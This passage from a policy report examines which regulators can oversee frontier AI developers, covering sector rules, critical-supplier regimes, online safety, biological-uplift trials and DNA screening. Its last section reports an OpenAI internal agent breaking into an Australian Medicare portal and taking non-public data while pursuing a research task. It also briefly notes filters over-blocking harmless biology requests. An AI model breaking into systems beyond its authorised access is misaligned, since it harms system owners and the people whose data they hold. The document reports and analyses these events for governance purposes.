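Publishing frameworks helps somewhat, since outsiders can compare them and criticise weak ones. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. Neither measure guarantees that anyone outside the company will repeat its tests. The EU's power to run its own evaluations is a stronger check, if the Commission uses it. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, but an auditor still has a reason to please the company that pays it. The government evaluators in the SAFE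 AI Act would be more independent and work much like the examiners who spend all year at the largest American banks.

Evaluators need the skill to judge what they see. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a proposed system of pre-release checks would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. The June draft would have raised CAISI's annual budget from $15 million to $100 million and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

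The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with roughly five frontier companies to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

But a regulator with only five companies to oversee depends on them for information and probably for recruits, which makes it easier for them to influence it. Companies are already trying to shape the law. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic, a frontier developer, had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The same companies would have an interest in how a regulator used its powers, though lobbying over a bill is different from capturing a regulator.

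Gersen's work on overlapping jurisdictions suggests a partial safeguard against a federal regulator that is too close to the industry to act. If Congress leaves state laws in place, California's attorney general can still act against a developer when the federal regulator doesn't. But developers would then have to follow several sets of rules, and each state could enforce only its own law. California's law doesn't give the state the power to stop a release.

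## Whether sector regulators can reach the companies that build models

A new law for frontier developers would be less urgent if existing regulators could already make those companies test and fix their models. Schwab and colleagues recorded 97 provisions on general-purpose AI in instruments that govern a single sector. Of these, 25 apply to developers, but only four of the 25 call for an evaluation of the model itself, and no regulator can enforce any of those four.

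Three of the four come from Singapore's 2026 health guidance. The fourth is in a technical paper that the UK's competition authority issued in 2024 alongside its review of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. In the same review, the authority committed to monitoring partnerships in the industry to understand how the market works. Such monitoring is natural for a competition authority, but it has little to do with whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

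All the enforceable sector provisions apply to AI systems already running inside organisations that a regulator supervises. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the sector route is faster and more enforceable but has a narrower reach. Their sample leaves out the United States and China, so it can't show what regulators could do to frontier developers based in their own country. Several such developers are based in the United States, but American bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance on models.

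### Reporting duties with older triggers

Regulators can often use their existing reporting channels to learn about AI failures. But companies usually still have to report only the events each channel was set up to cover, so a duty to report fraud doesn't cover a model failure that involves no fraud.

Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious AI incidents. Eight of them use channels that regulators built for financial crime, cyber incidents, breaches of personal or health data, or online safety. Seven of the eight are guidance. The exception is a set of Indian rules from 2026 for online intermediaries, such as social networks. An intermediary must report material involving an offence if another law already requires that offence to be reported. If it fails to act, it loses its protection from liability for what users post.

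Suppose a bank employee discovers that the bank's chat assistant will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The bank may have nothing to report under the rules on data protection, service outages or money laundering, because it has lost no customer data, the assistant still works and nobody has moved money suspiciously. It can switch off the assistant without telling a regulator, the developer or anyone else who uses the model. A hospital that later makes the same discovery may not have to tell anyone either.

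Regulators can change a trigger without building a new channel, as Israel's anti-money-laundering authority did for generative AI and deepfakes. A new trigger can help a regulator notice AI sooner, but the regulator still covers only its own field, which in this case is financial crime.

Some financial regulators require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause. Schwab and colleagues found no equivalent in any of the 101 AI instruments they examined. Each reporting duty covers only what a single organisation controls. If the same fault appeared in several companies' models, no public body in the twenty jurisdictions would be responsible for combining the reports.

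### Financial supervisors and frontier cyber risk

Financial supervisors probably have the best chance of reaching developers. They have considerable power over banks, and in 2026 they had an urgent reason to use it because frontier models had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Berchem's *A joint regulator warning*, a note from the law firm Burges Salmon, connects a British warning in May with newly released frontier models and mentions Anthropic's Mythos model. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reportedly hacked outside organisations by the end of August.

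The British warning was a joint statement on 15 May by the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury. They judged that the models' cyber capabilities already exceeded those of a skilled human, at greater speed and scale and lower cost. They told firms to make sure board members understand the risk, to take into account the added risk of systems that vendors no longer support when making investment decisions, and to consider whether they have the right insurance. They also said firms should be able to find and fix software flaws faster and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate. For example, a bank that now installs security updates once a month might have to install many more within days.

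The authorities addressed all these requests to regulated firms. Developers have no supervisor to send them such requests, and the statement mentions them at most as outside suppliers whose risks a bank should manage. A footnote says the authorities did not intend to introduce new expectations, although Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) describes the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules.

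In an August letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, said he wanted financial firms to get better at recovering from attacks and to make sure that important technology suppliers could withstand them. This includes being able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning empty machines, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) explains.

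Bailey also called on governments to take "appropriate steps to support safe and responsible model release and deployment" (FSB, 2026). He warned that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, Seers reported for Reuters. The letter puts no duty on developers, and the FSB has no power to impose one. The FSB promised only to look for steps it could take within its mandate. Orrick (2026) points out that the practices the FSB had proposed for financial firms in June were not meant to address the risks of frontier models, although some of them would help.

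Australia's financial regulators also wrote open letters about weak AI governance and the cyber risks of frontier models, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

South Korea's 2026 guidelines for the financial sector deal with incidents more directly. They call on financial companies to report to their supervisor immediately if an AI incident could grow into a threat to the whole financial system, even if they only fear such an incident. This trigger is broader than the one in the EU's Code of Practice, under which a developer first decides whether a near miss seriously undermines its case that the model is safe enough. But the Korean guidelines are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for not reporting.

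They also apply only to financial companies. South Korea's general AI law places duties on developers, but Schwab and colleagues found that neither the law nor its implementing decree created a channel for reporting serious incidents. In July 2026 the government was consulting on a notice for operators of high-performance AI, which might partly fill this gap. For now, a Korean bank has clearer instructions for reporting a dangerous AI failure than the company that trained the model.

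A good argument for concentrating on banks is that better defences protect them even from an attacker who uses an open-weight model. The authorities that issued the British and Korean documents also have little power to give developers orders. But someone still has to decide whether a model that outperforms skilled hackers is ready for release, and Bailey's letter treats that as a question for governments.

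### Critical suppliers

Financial regulators in the UK and the EU can oversee some companies that are not financial firms. Many banks rely on the same few technology suppliers, so one failure can affect all of them. A cloud outage in October 2025 disrupted numerous financial firms (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). AI adds to this dependence. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems, meaning those that matter most to a firm, at UK financial firms (Wraight 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

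The UK Treasury designates companies as critical third parties, generally on recommendations from the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. Before designating a company, the Treasury consults it and considers whether a disruption could endanger financial stability or confidence in the financial system. A designated company does not become an authorised financial firm, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

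Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms keep registers of their contracts for computing and communications services. The EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities collect these registers, then work with national regulators to assess how critical each supplier is, according to a notice from Spain's markets regulator, the CNMV (2025). A supplier then has six weeks to object before the decision becomes final, as described in RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

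| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | The Treasury | The three EU financial authorities |
| First designations | July 2026 | November 2025 |
| Number of suppliers | Nine by mid-November 2026 | 19 on the first list |
| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM |
| Regulators' tools | Rules, information requests, investigations, yearly self-assessments | Yearly risk analyses, reporting duties, on-site inspections |

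Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the UK's nine or on the EU's first list, which the EU authorities update every year. Google and Microsoft train AI models, but the Treasury designated the subsidiaries that sell their cloud services. If a bank buys access to Google's models through Google Cloud, regulators might treat that access as part of a critical service, but they would still mainly check whether the bank could rely on it.

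The Treasury could designate a developer headquartered abroad. In July it named British and European subsidiaries, and in November it added two American companies, BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P. The law sets no limit on the number of designations, although the government expects it to stay small, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. In the EU, a supplier that the authorities have not chosen can volunteer for designation, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. If enough banks came to depend on one company's models, that company could realistically be designated.

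If the Treasury designated OpenAI, the financial regulators could ask how the company would restore its service after a failure and what it would tell banks during a major incident. OpenAI would also have to submit a self-assessment every year, a duty that Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) describes. But the regulators would oversee only the resilience of the services that UK finance relies on, so they would have little basis for asking whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Even the cyber risk in Bailey's letter would fall largely outside their oversight, because an attacker can use the same model through an ordinary account.

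The regime's aim could also conflict with frontier safety. Financial regulators oversee a critical supplier to keep its service running, but a developer that discovers a dangerous capability may need to shut the model down. The more banks depend on the model, the more a shutdown would cost them, which would give regulators a reason to resist it.

The UK government has tried to go further through cybersecurity law. On 19 October 2026 it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it learn how AI-related incidents occur and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) explains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that if an energy company or data centre uses a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the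 developer, require it to test its models and impose sanctions if it refused.

These powers would go well beyond keeping a service available. They would still apply only if an important organisation used the model, and the government planned to consult industry and write secondary legislation before putting the details into effect. Smith opposes the clause, partly because the government introduced it late in the bill's passage. Smith also worries about losing access to foreign models, and cites a finding that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. The UK has no law for frontier developers, so if regulation caused the British delays, it must have been other rules.

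In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still identified large gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models. Other gaps concern mandatory incident reporting, evidence of safety before release and the power to stop a dangerous model.

### Sexual images and online safety

Online-safety regulators can reach developers more directly because some developers run online services themselves. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after people used Grok, an AI chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women and of children. X and Grok's developer, xAI, belonged to the same corporate group, so this was an unusually favourable case for the regulator.

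The Online Safety Act requires a service like X to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, reduce that risk and take the content down when it learns of it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The duties apply to X because its users share material with one another. The Act also covers search services and sites that publish pornography, but Parliament did not write it with chatbots in mind.

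xAI also offered Grok as a separate service, where a user could make an image without posting it to anyone. Ofcom announced in February that, because of how the Act applies to chatbots, it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on that service. It could consider whether xAI had adequate age checks for pornography. The same model could therefore produce the same image in both places, while Ofcom had much stronger powers over one of them.

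The UK's data-protection regulator opened its own investigations into X and xAI that month. It could include xAI, the developer, because making a sexualised image of a real person can involve processing that person's data. Data-protection law can apply whether or not users share the image, but it would not help with an image of an invented person or with instructions for making a weapon.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 filled some of the gaps. It criminalised making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to produce sexual images of children. It also provided for authorised testing of models. Previously, a developer that tested whether its model could produce such images risked committing a crime if the model produced one. The Act also gave ministers the power to extend the Online Safety Act to illegal AI-generated content through later regulations.

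The offence can apply to a developer, but it is aimed at tools built for abuse, not at general-purpose models that can produce the images despite their developers' efforts. The testing provision lets developers check a model but does not require them to. Schwab and colleagues count twelve binding provisions on general-purpose AI in British law, all of them in these two Acts, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

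Australia's 2024 online-safety standard has a similar limit. It is one of the few binding instruments in the sample to define general-purpose AI or a branch of it, but it requires suppliers of internet services, not suppliers of models, to assess risks. Yet a model's developer largely determines whether it can make sexual images of children by choosing the training data and tuning the model for safety. An online service can block requests for such images and remove them, but a person can make them with an open-weight model on a home computer without using any service.

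### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 the US National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects government communications, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report. The agency also wanted them to limit later work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

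The agency reportedly made a request, not a legal order. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The testing scheme in the June executive order, in which the agency's director has a role, is also voluntary for developers.

The agency reached the developers before anyone had used the weaknesses for an attack, which few of the sector rules could have done. However, it is not a sector regulator, and its request concerned particular research findings. It also relied on the companies choosing to share what they knew, and it apparently could not make them accept the rest of the request.

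### Pressure through customers

Sector regulators have the most influence over a developer that wants to sell to the organisations they supervise. The UAE central bank's 2026 note calls for annual cybersecurity reviews of licensed institutions' AI suppliers by qualified outsiders. A developer that refused a review could lose those institutions as customers. Japan's government has similar influence as a buyer. Its 2026 procurement guideline provides for checks on generative AI before release and after a major model update, but the checks bind only companies that sell to the government.

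A developer can often satisfy such a customer without changing the model for anyone else. It might add filters to the bank's version, store the bank's data separately and supply more documents. Customers also have limited reasons to ask for safety measures that don't benefit them. A bank will pay for a more secure assistant because a leak would cost it money, but it gains almost nothing from a test for biological uplift. A financial supervisor could tell banks to buy only models that have passed such a test, but it would have to explain how the rule protected banks, their customers or the financial system.

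This pressure also depends on the developer selling its model. A bank supervisor has no influence over a model that the developer uses only for its own research, and little over one that anyone can download for free.

Sector regulators can therefore reach a developer that supplies banks, runs an online service, processes personal data or sells a medical device. Criminal law can reach one that builds a tool for abuse. These powers can make a frontier model safer in a particular use, and they sometimes give a regulator a reason to question the company that trained it. But they do not generally let a sector regulator decide which tests the model must pass before its developer uses or releases it.

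## Who is responsible for biological uplift

Several public bodies control some of the steps between asking a question and making a biological weapon. It is less clear whether any of them is responsible for the help an AI model adds, even though governments have controlled dangerous pathogens for decades and health regulators were among the first to deal with AI. How much this matters depends on how much help models give.

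### What the evidence says about uplift

Researchers usually measure uplift by comparing the performance of a group given a model and the internet with that of a group given only the internet. The results so far depend heavily on whether participants work in a laboratory or at a computer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which found no clear effect from access to AI models. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 who could use leading models with safety filters switched off completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent). People with models got further through the intermediate steps. In a pooled analysis, they were an estimated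 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

Models helped novices much more with work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Models working alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them.

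One explanation for the difference is that novices often lack hands-on skill more than knowledge, as Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. But bad advice from the models also contributed to the laboratory result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from one of the tasks. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people in the group with models chose the right materials. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The models had frequently given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

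Some more recent trials test written plans instead of laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Amazon, asked non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a language model. The researchers confirmed a material improvement from using the model only for radiological weapons.

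The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used Beam, a new model, and ten used a rival, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Beam's developer concluded that neither model materially helps novices. But the trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift over the internet, and twenty people are too few to detect a modest difference.

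All these trials recruited novices or people with little training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Developers also worry more about skilled users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Mythos 5, which is available only to selected partners, and Fable 5, a public version of the same model with extra safeguards. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judges that it falls short of the company's threshold for novel ones. It calls this conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

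Outsiders can only partly check such judgments. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the equivalent finding for a later model relied mostly on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts.

On this evidence, mid-2025 models gave novices little practical help in a laboratory, while current models may give real help to people who already have some skill. Whoever is responsible for this risk would have to test each new generation of models, because results for one generation may not hold for the next.

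### Decisions that developers make alone

Developers currently largely decide which tests to run and how to respond to the results. In 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons. In August 2026 it cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocks by about 85 percent because the filters had been stopping too many harmless ones (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It kept its block on riskier work such as virology.

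Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, while the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. The company also disclosed that it had left its biological filters off contractors' chats for eleven months.

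None of these choices needed a public body's approval. Some are easy to defend, since a filter that blocks vaccine research also does harm.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, includes cases of biological misuse. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, a physician's newsletter, counts five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, and stresses that Anthropic blocked them voluntarily. According to the American radio station WDBO, the company had aimed the safeguards on its older models mostly at novices, whereas these users were scientists. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", so the company decided which authority, if any, to tell about each case.

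### The possible owners

The table applies the four-part ownership test to the bodies most plausibly responsible for biological uplift. Each row covers the equivalent bodies in the United States, the UK and the EU unless otherwise noted.

| Possible owner | Mandate | Reach | Trigger before harm | Power to act | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and device regulators | Patient safety | Makers of medical products | Product application | Can refuse or withdraw a product | Mandate, and usually reach |
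| Laboratory biosafety bodies | Safe handling of pathogens | Laboratories | Registration or notice of work | Can stop the work | Reach over developers |
| Authorities for DNA-synthesis screening | Dangerous DNA orders | Some buyers or sellers | An order | Mostly guidance or funding conditions | Reach and power |
| Export-control agencies | Spread of weapons technology | Exporters | An export | Licences and penalties | Trigger |
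| Security agencies | Weapons plots and programmes | Suspects; developers mostly by request | Suspicion of a person or group | Strong against suspects | Power over models |
| AI testing institutes (US and UK) | Yes, by policy | Developers that agree | None in law | None | Reach, trigger and power |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Developers that offer models in the EU | Notice at the computing threshold; report by release | Can order changes, restrict a model and fine | No part outright |

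The bodies in the first five rows have powers over other things, but not over the model itself. The testing institutes can examine the model but cannot make a developer change it.

### Why a health regulator has no case to open

American, British and EU medical device laws depend on whether a product's maker intends it for a medical purpose, which regulators judge mainly from what the company says about it. A company that offers a chatbot for writing, coding and general questions usually makes no medical claims about it.

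Suppose a user asks that chatbot for help in making a pathogen more dangerous. The FDA has no application to review and no product licence to suspend, because the developer never needed its permission to sell the chatbot. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products, but the chatbot is not a device, and nobody has yet been harmed. The FDA's staff may know a lot about viruses but still have no legal reason to contact the developer.

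If the developer later sold a version to hospitals as a diagnostic tool, the FDA could review whether its diagnoses were accurate and whether doctors could use it safely. A model could pass that review and still give dangerous help to someone who uses it through an ordinary account, so health regulators' early experience with AI device applications helps little here.

Public-health agencies come closer in one respect, because they are responsible for outbreaks whatever the cause. But they normally start work on a particular outbreak when people fall ill, which is too late to prevent the model from helping to cause it.

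### Laboratories, exports and security

Laboratory biosafety bodies become involved early enough. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before it may hold pathogens and toxins on an official list, and inspectors can visit it. In the UK, laboratories must notify the Health and Safety Executive of certain work with dangerous organisms, and national authorities in the EU run similar systems for genetically modified organisms.

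These bodies could investigate a registered laboratory if somebody told them its scientists had asked a chatbot for worrying help, but they couldn't order the chatbot's developer to test or change the model. They would also have trouble finding an unregistered person working in secret, the kind of person uplift might newly enable.

Export controls cover listed pathogens, some laboratory equipment and the technical knowledge needed to misuse them. They generally exempt public information and apply only when something crosses a border or goes to a foreigner. A developer that releases a model to users in its own country may never trigger them. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, but in May it announced plans to rescind the rule. Even that rule restricted only where the weights could go, regardless of what information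 users could get from the model.

The United States briefly had a better way of choosing which models to oversee. A 2023 executive order used defence-production powers to make developers of the largest models report their safety-test results to the government, including results on biological weapons. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A voluntary testing scheme replaced part of it in June 2026, but that scheme selects models by their cyber capabilities.

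Police and intelligence agencies can act against someone planning an attack, and they can ask a developer for information about a suspect. They might well be the first to learn of a plot. But they usually need a suspect to investigate, and they don't have one when the concern is that a model could help thousands of unknown people.

### DNA-synthesis screening

The best-developed downstream control is screening by companies that make DNA to order. Before filling an order, companies that screen compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If there is a match, a specialist decides whether the customer has a legitimate need, and the company can refuse the order. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, including an open-weight model that its developer can no longer withdraw.

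None of the three jurisdictions appears to have had a general legal duty to screen in force by December 2026.

- **United States:** A 2024 federal framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. It put no duty on a company whose customers had no federal money. An executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Gounder still listed DNA screening among the gaps in American rules in September 2026.
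- **United Kingdom:** The government published screening guidance in October 2024. Companies can follow it voluntarily.
- **European Union:** The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. Its proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments before it can bind anyone.

Many large suppliers screen without being legally required to, because they don't want to sell someone the materials for a weapon. But a customer refused by one company can look for another that doesn't screen, and companies that screen lose business to those that don't. A legal duty to screen would deal with both problems within a country, but not with suppliers abroad.

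Screening would have other weaknesses even if every company had to do it. A database of known threats is less useful against a new sequence that functions like a known threat but doesn't resemble it. Customer checks work poorly when the customer is a scientist with a real institution and a plausible project, like those in Anthropic's report. Some laboratories make DNA on their own machines, so there is no order to screen. Screening also can't stop someone who already has the organism or who wants to make a weapon that requires no synthetic DNA.

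AI may also make the screening easier to evade. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the median human expert on a task that tested evasion of screening. Whether a member of the public can get such help depends partly on the developer's safeguards, so screening is not fully independent of those safeguards.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct step up in biological capability over earlier models. But an early version, with the separate biological filters turned off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, the company supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio received access on 26 October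 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

This is a good case for outside testing before release, because the testers found a weakness in time for the developer to fix it. A DNA company could not have found the weakness, and a regulator of DNA companies would have had no power to ask for the fix.

### Biological risk in laws on developers

The EU, California and South Korea all put safety duties on developers, but they treat biological risk very differently.

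The EU's Code of Practice is the most specific. A developer that signs its safety chapter must assess whether a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The assessment covers both making an attack possible for more people and increasing the damage an attacker could do, so it has to consider skilled users as well as novices. The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead, using criteria that it proposes and the AI Office can question.

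The Code is detailed but has limited legal force. Schwab and colleagues explain that following it helps a developer show compliance with the AI Act but does not conclusively prove it. Following a formal EU technical standard would give a developer a legal presumption of compliance, but no such standard yet exists for general-purpose models. A 2026 amendment to the Act also removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid across the EU. Developers that don't sign the Code must still meet their duties under the Act.

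California's SB 53 includes biological weapons in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do this is by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. The definition therefore would not cover a model that repeats a textbook, but it might cover one that could replace an experienced adviser.

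A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it assesses such risks, and must summarise its assessments when it releases a new frontier model. If testing shows that the model gives expert-level help, the finding should appear in the framework and the summary. The 15-day duty to report a critical safety incident would not normally apply, because for a weapon that duty begins when the risk has led to harm.

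South Korea's AI Framework Act names no catastrophic domain. Schwab and colleagues found that its risk provisions refer to broader concerns such as critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. An engineered outbreak would threaten public health, so a Korean official could argue that the Act covers it. But a developer could assess its model's effects on hospitals and patients, report the results to the science ministry, and never test whether the model helps people make weapons.

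### Provisions on weapons uplift in twenty jurisdictions

Outside those three laws, rules on weapons uplift are rare. Schwab and colleagues found only eleven provisions on risk assessment that name CBRN uplift. Six call for an assessment before release, of which five come from the EU and one from a voluntary testing framework in Singapore. Three others give the task to public authorities, including a Taiwanese framework that directs sector authorities to classify AI risks in fifteen domains.

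Testing and prohibition are rarer still. Only two instruments call for human-uplift tests, which compare what people can do with and without a model: the EU's Code and a 2024 document in which the UK's AI Security Institute describes its own approach to evaluation. Of 127 prohibitions, only one deals with CBRN weapons.

A company may also keep its assessment to itself. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions in the sample, across all kinds of risk, require anyone to share the result with a named authority. If a developer finds that its model gives dangerous help, a public body in most of these jurisdictions would learn of it only if the developer chose to disclose it.

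These counts leave out defence and national-security instruments, many of which governments do not publish. A security agency could have a secret agreement with a developer, or a power that no public document connects with AI, so some agencies may be responsible for the risk without appearing in the counts. The sample also leaves out the United States, where Hung and colleagues found that national security is among the sectors federal AI documents cover most. They caution that the volume of documents does not show how well anyone governs a risk.

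Having a responsible agency that is not publicly identified would be better than having none. But a hospital or DNA company that noticed something worrying would not know whom to tell, and legislators could not easily check whether the agency was doing the work.

### Where the risk has an owner

**In the EU, the AI Office is responsible.** It has had all four parts since enforcement began in August 2026. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, only the EU has one that can act on its findings. The Office has yet to show that it will use these powers against a frontier developer over a biological risk. It can restrict a model only within the EU, so an attacker elsewhere could keep using the model, and a resulting outbreak could spread into the EU. If the developer has released the weights, people in the EU may also keep their copies.

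**California is partly responsible for regulating biological uplift.** Its mandate names biological weapons, covers the main American developers, and applies when they release a model. But the state cannot stop a release or set the level of risk a developer may accept.

**Public law does not make any US federal agency responsible for biological uplift from AI.** Federal agencies control pathogens, exports and research money, and the government's AI testing body can examine models when developers agree. But no agency has to decide whether a model gives too much biological help, and none has clear authority to enforce such a decision. The bills before Congress would change this by creating a regulator with power over model releases.

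**No UK body is responsible for biological uplift either,** although the AI Security Institute is one of the better-equipped candidates. It runs human-uplift tests and has the expertise to interpret them. If it found that a model gave serious help with a weapon, it could warn the developer and ministers, but it could not require the developer to fix the model or delay its release.

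## Who is responsible for autonomous behaviour

The police can arrest someone who uses a model to make a weapon, but autonomy risk may involve no such person, because the AI system takes the harmful action without anyone asking it to. In 2026, AI agents from several developers got into government and company computer systems, and officials had to work out whose job it was to respond.

### The breach of a Medicare portal

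Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. Its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the model was still in training.

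OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, at 2.42am Australian time, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It used an address meant for cyber-security tip-offs from the public. In the email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", said it had found no evidence that the model had read patient records, and offered a briefing.

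OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the breach. Staff found the email the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email, and 92 days after the breach.

The government's own delay had a different cause. Staff received an email about a software flaw, so they checked for one. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government had good processes for malicious attacks, but that they were poorly suited to a novel incident of this kind. Officials weren't sure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. The review also found the timing and method of OpenAI's first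 disclosure inadequate.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects of the Medicare breach as minor, but Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that the incident might have compromised three other government systems. Even a minor breach is a fair test of who is in charge, because an email about a much worse breach could have gone to the same inbox.

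### What four Australian authorities could do

*Keep Australians safe*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, had already left each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field, while the AI Safety Institute monitors and tests AI and shares what it learns. The breach involved at least four fields: privacy, health, cyber security and policing.

Australian privacy law requires an organisation to notify the privacy commissioner and the people affected when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. That duty probably did not apply here, because the portal held non-sensitive statistics and the government had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. If it had applied, the duty would have fallen on Services Australia, which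 held the data and did not know about the breach until OpenAI's email.

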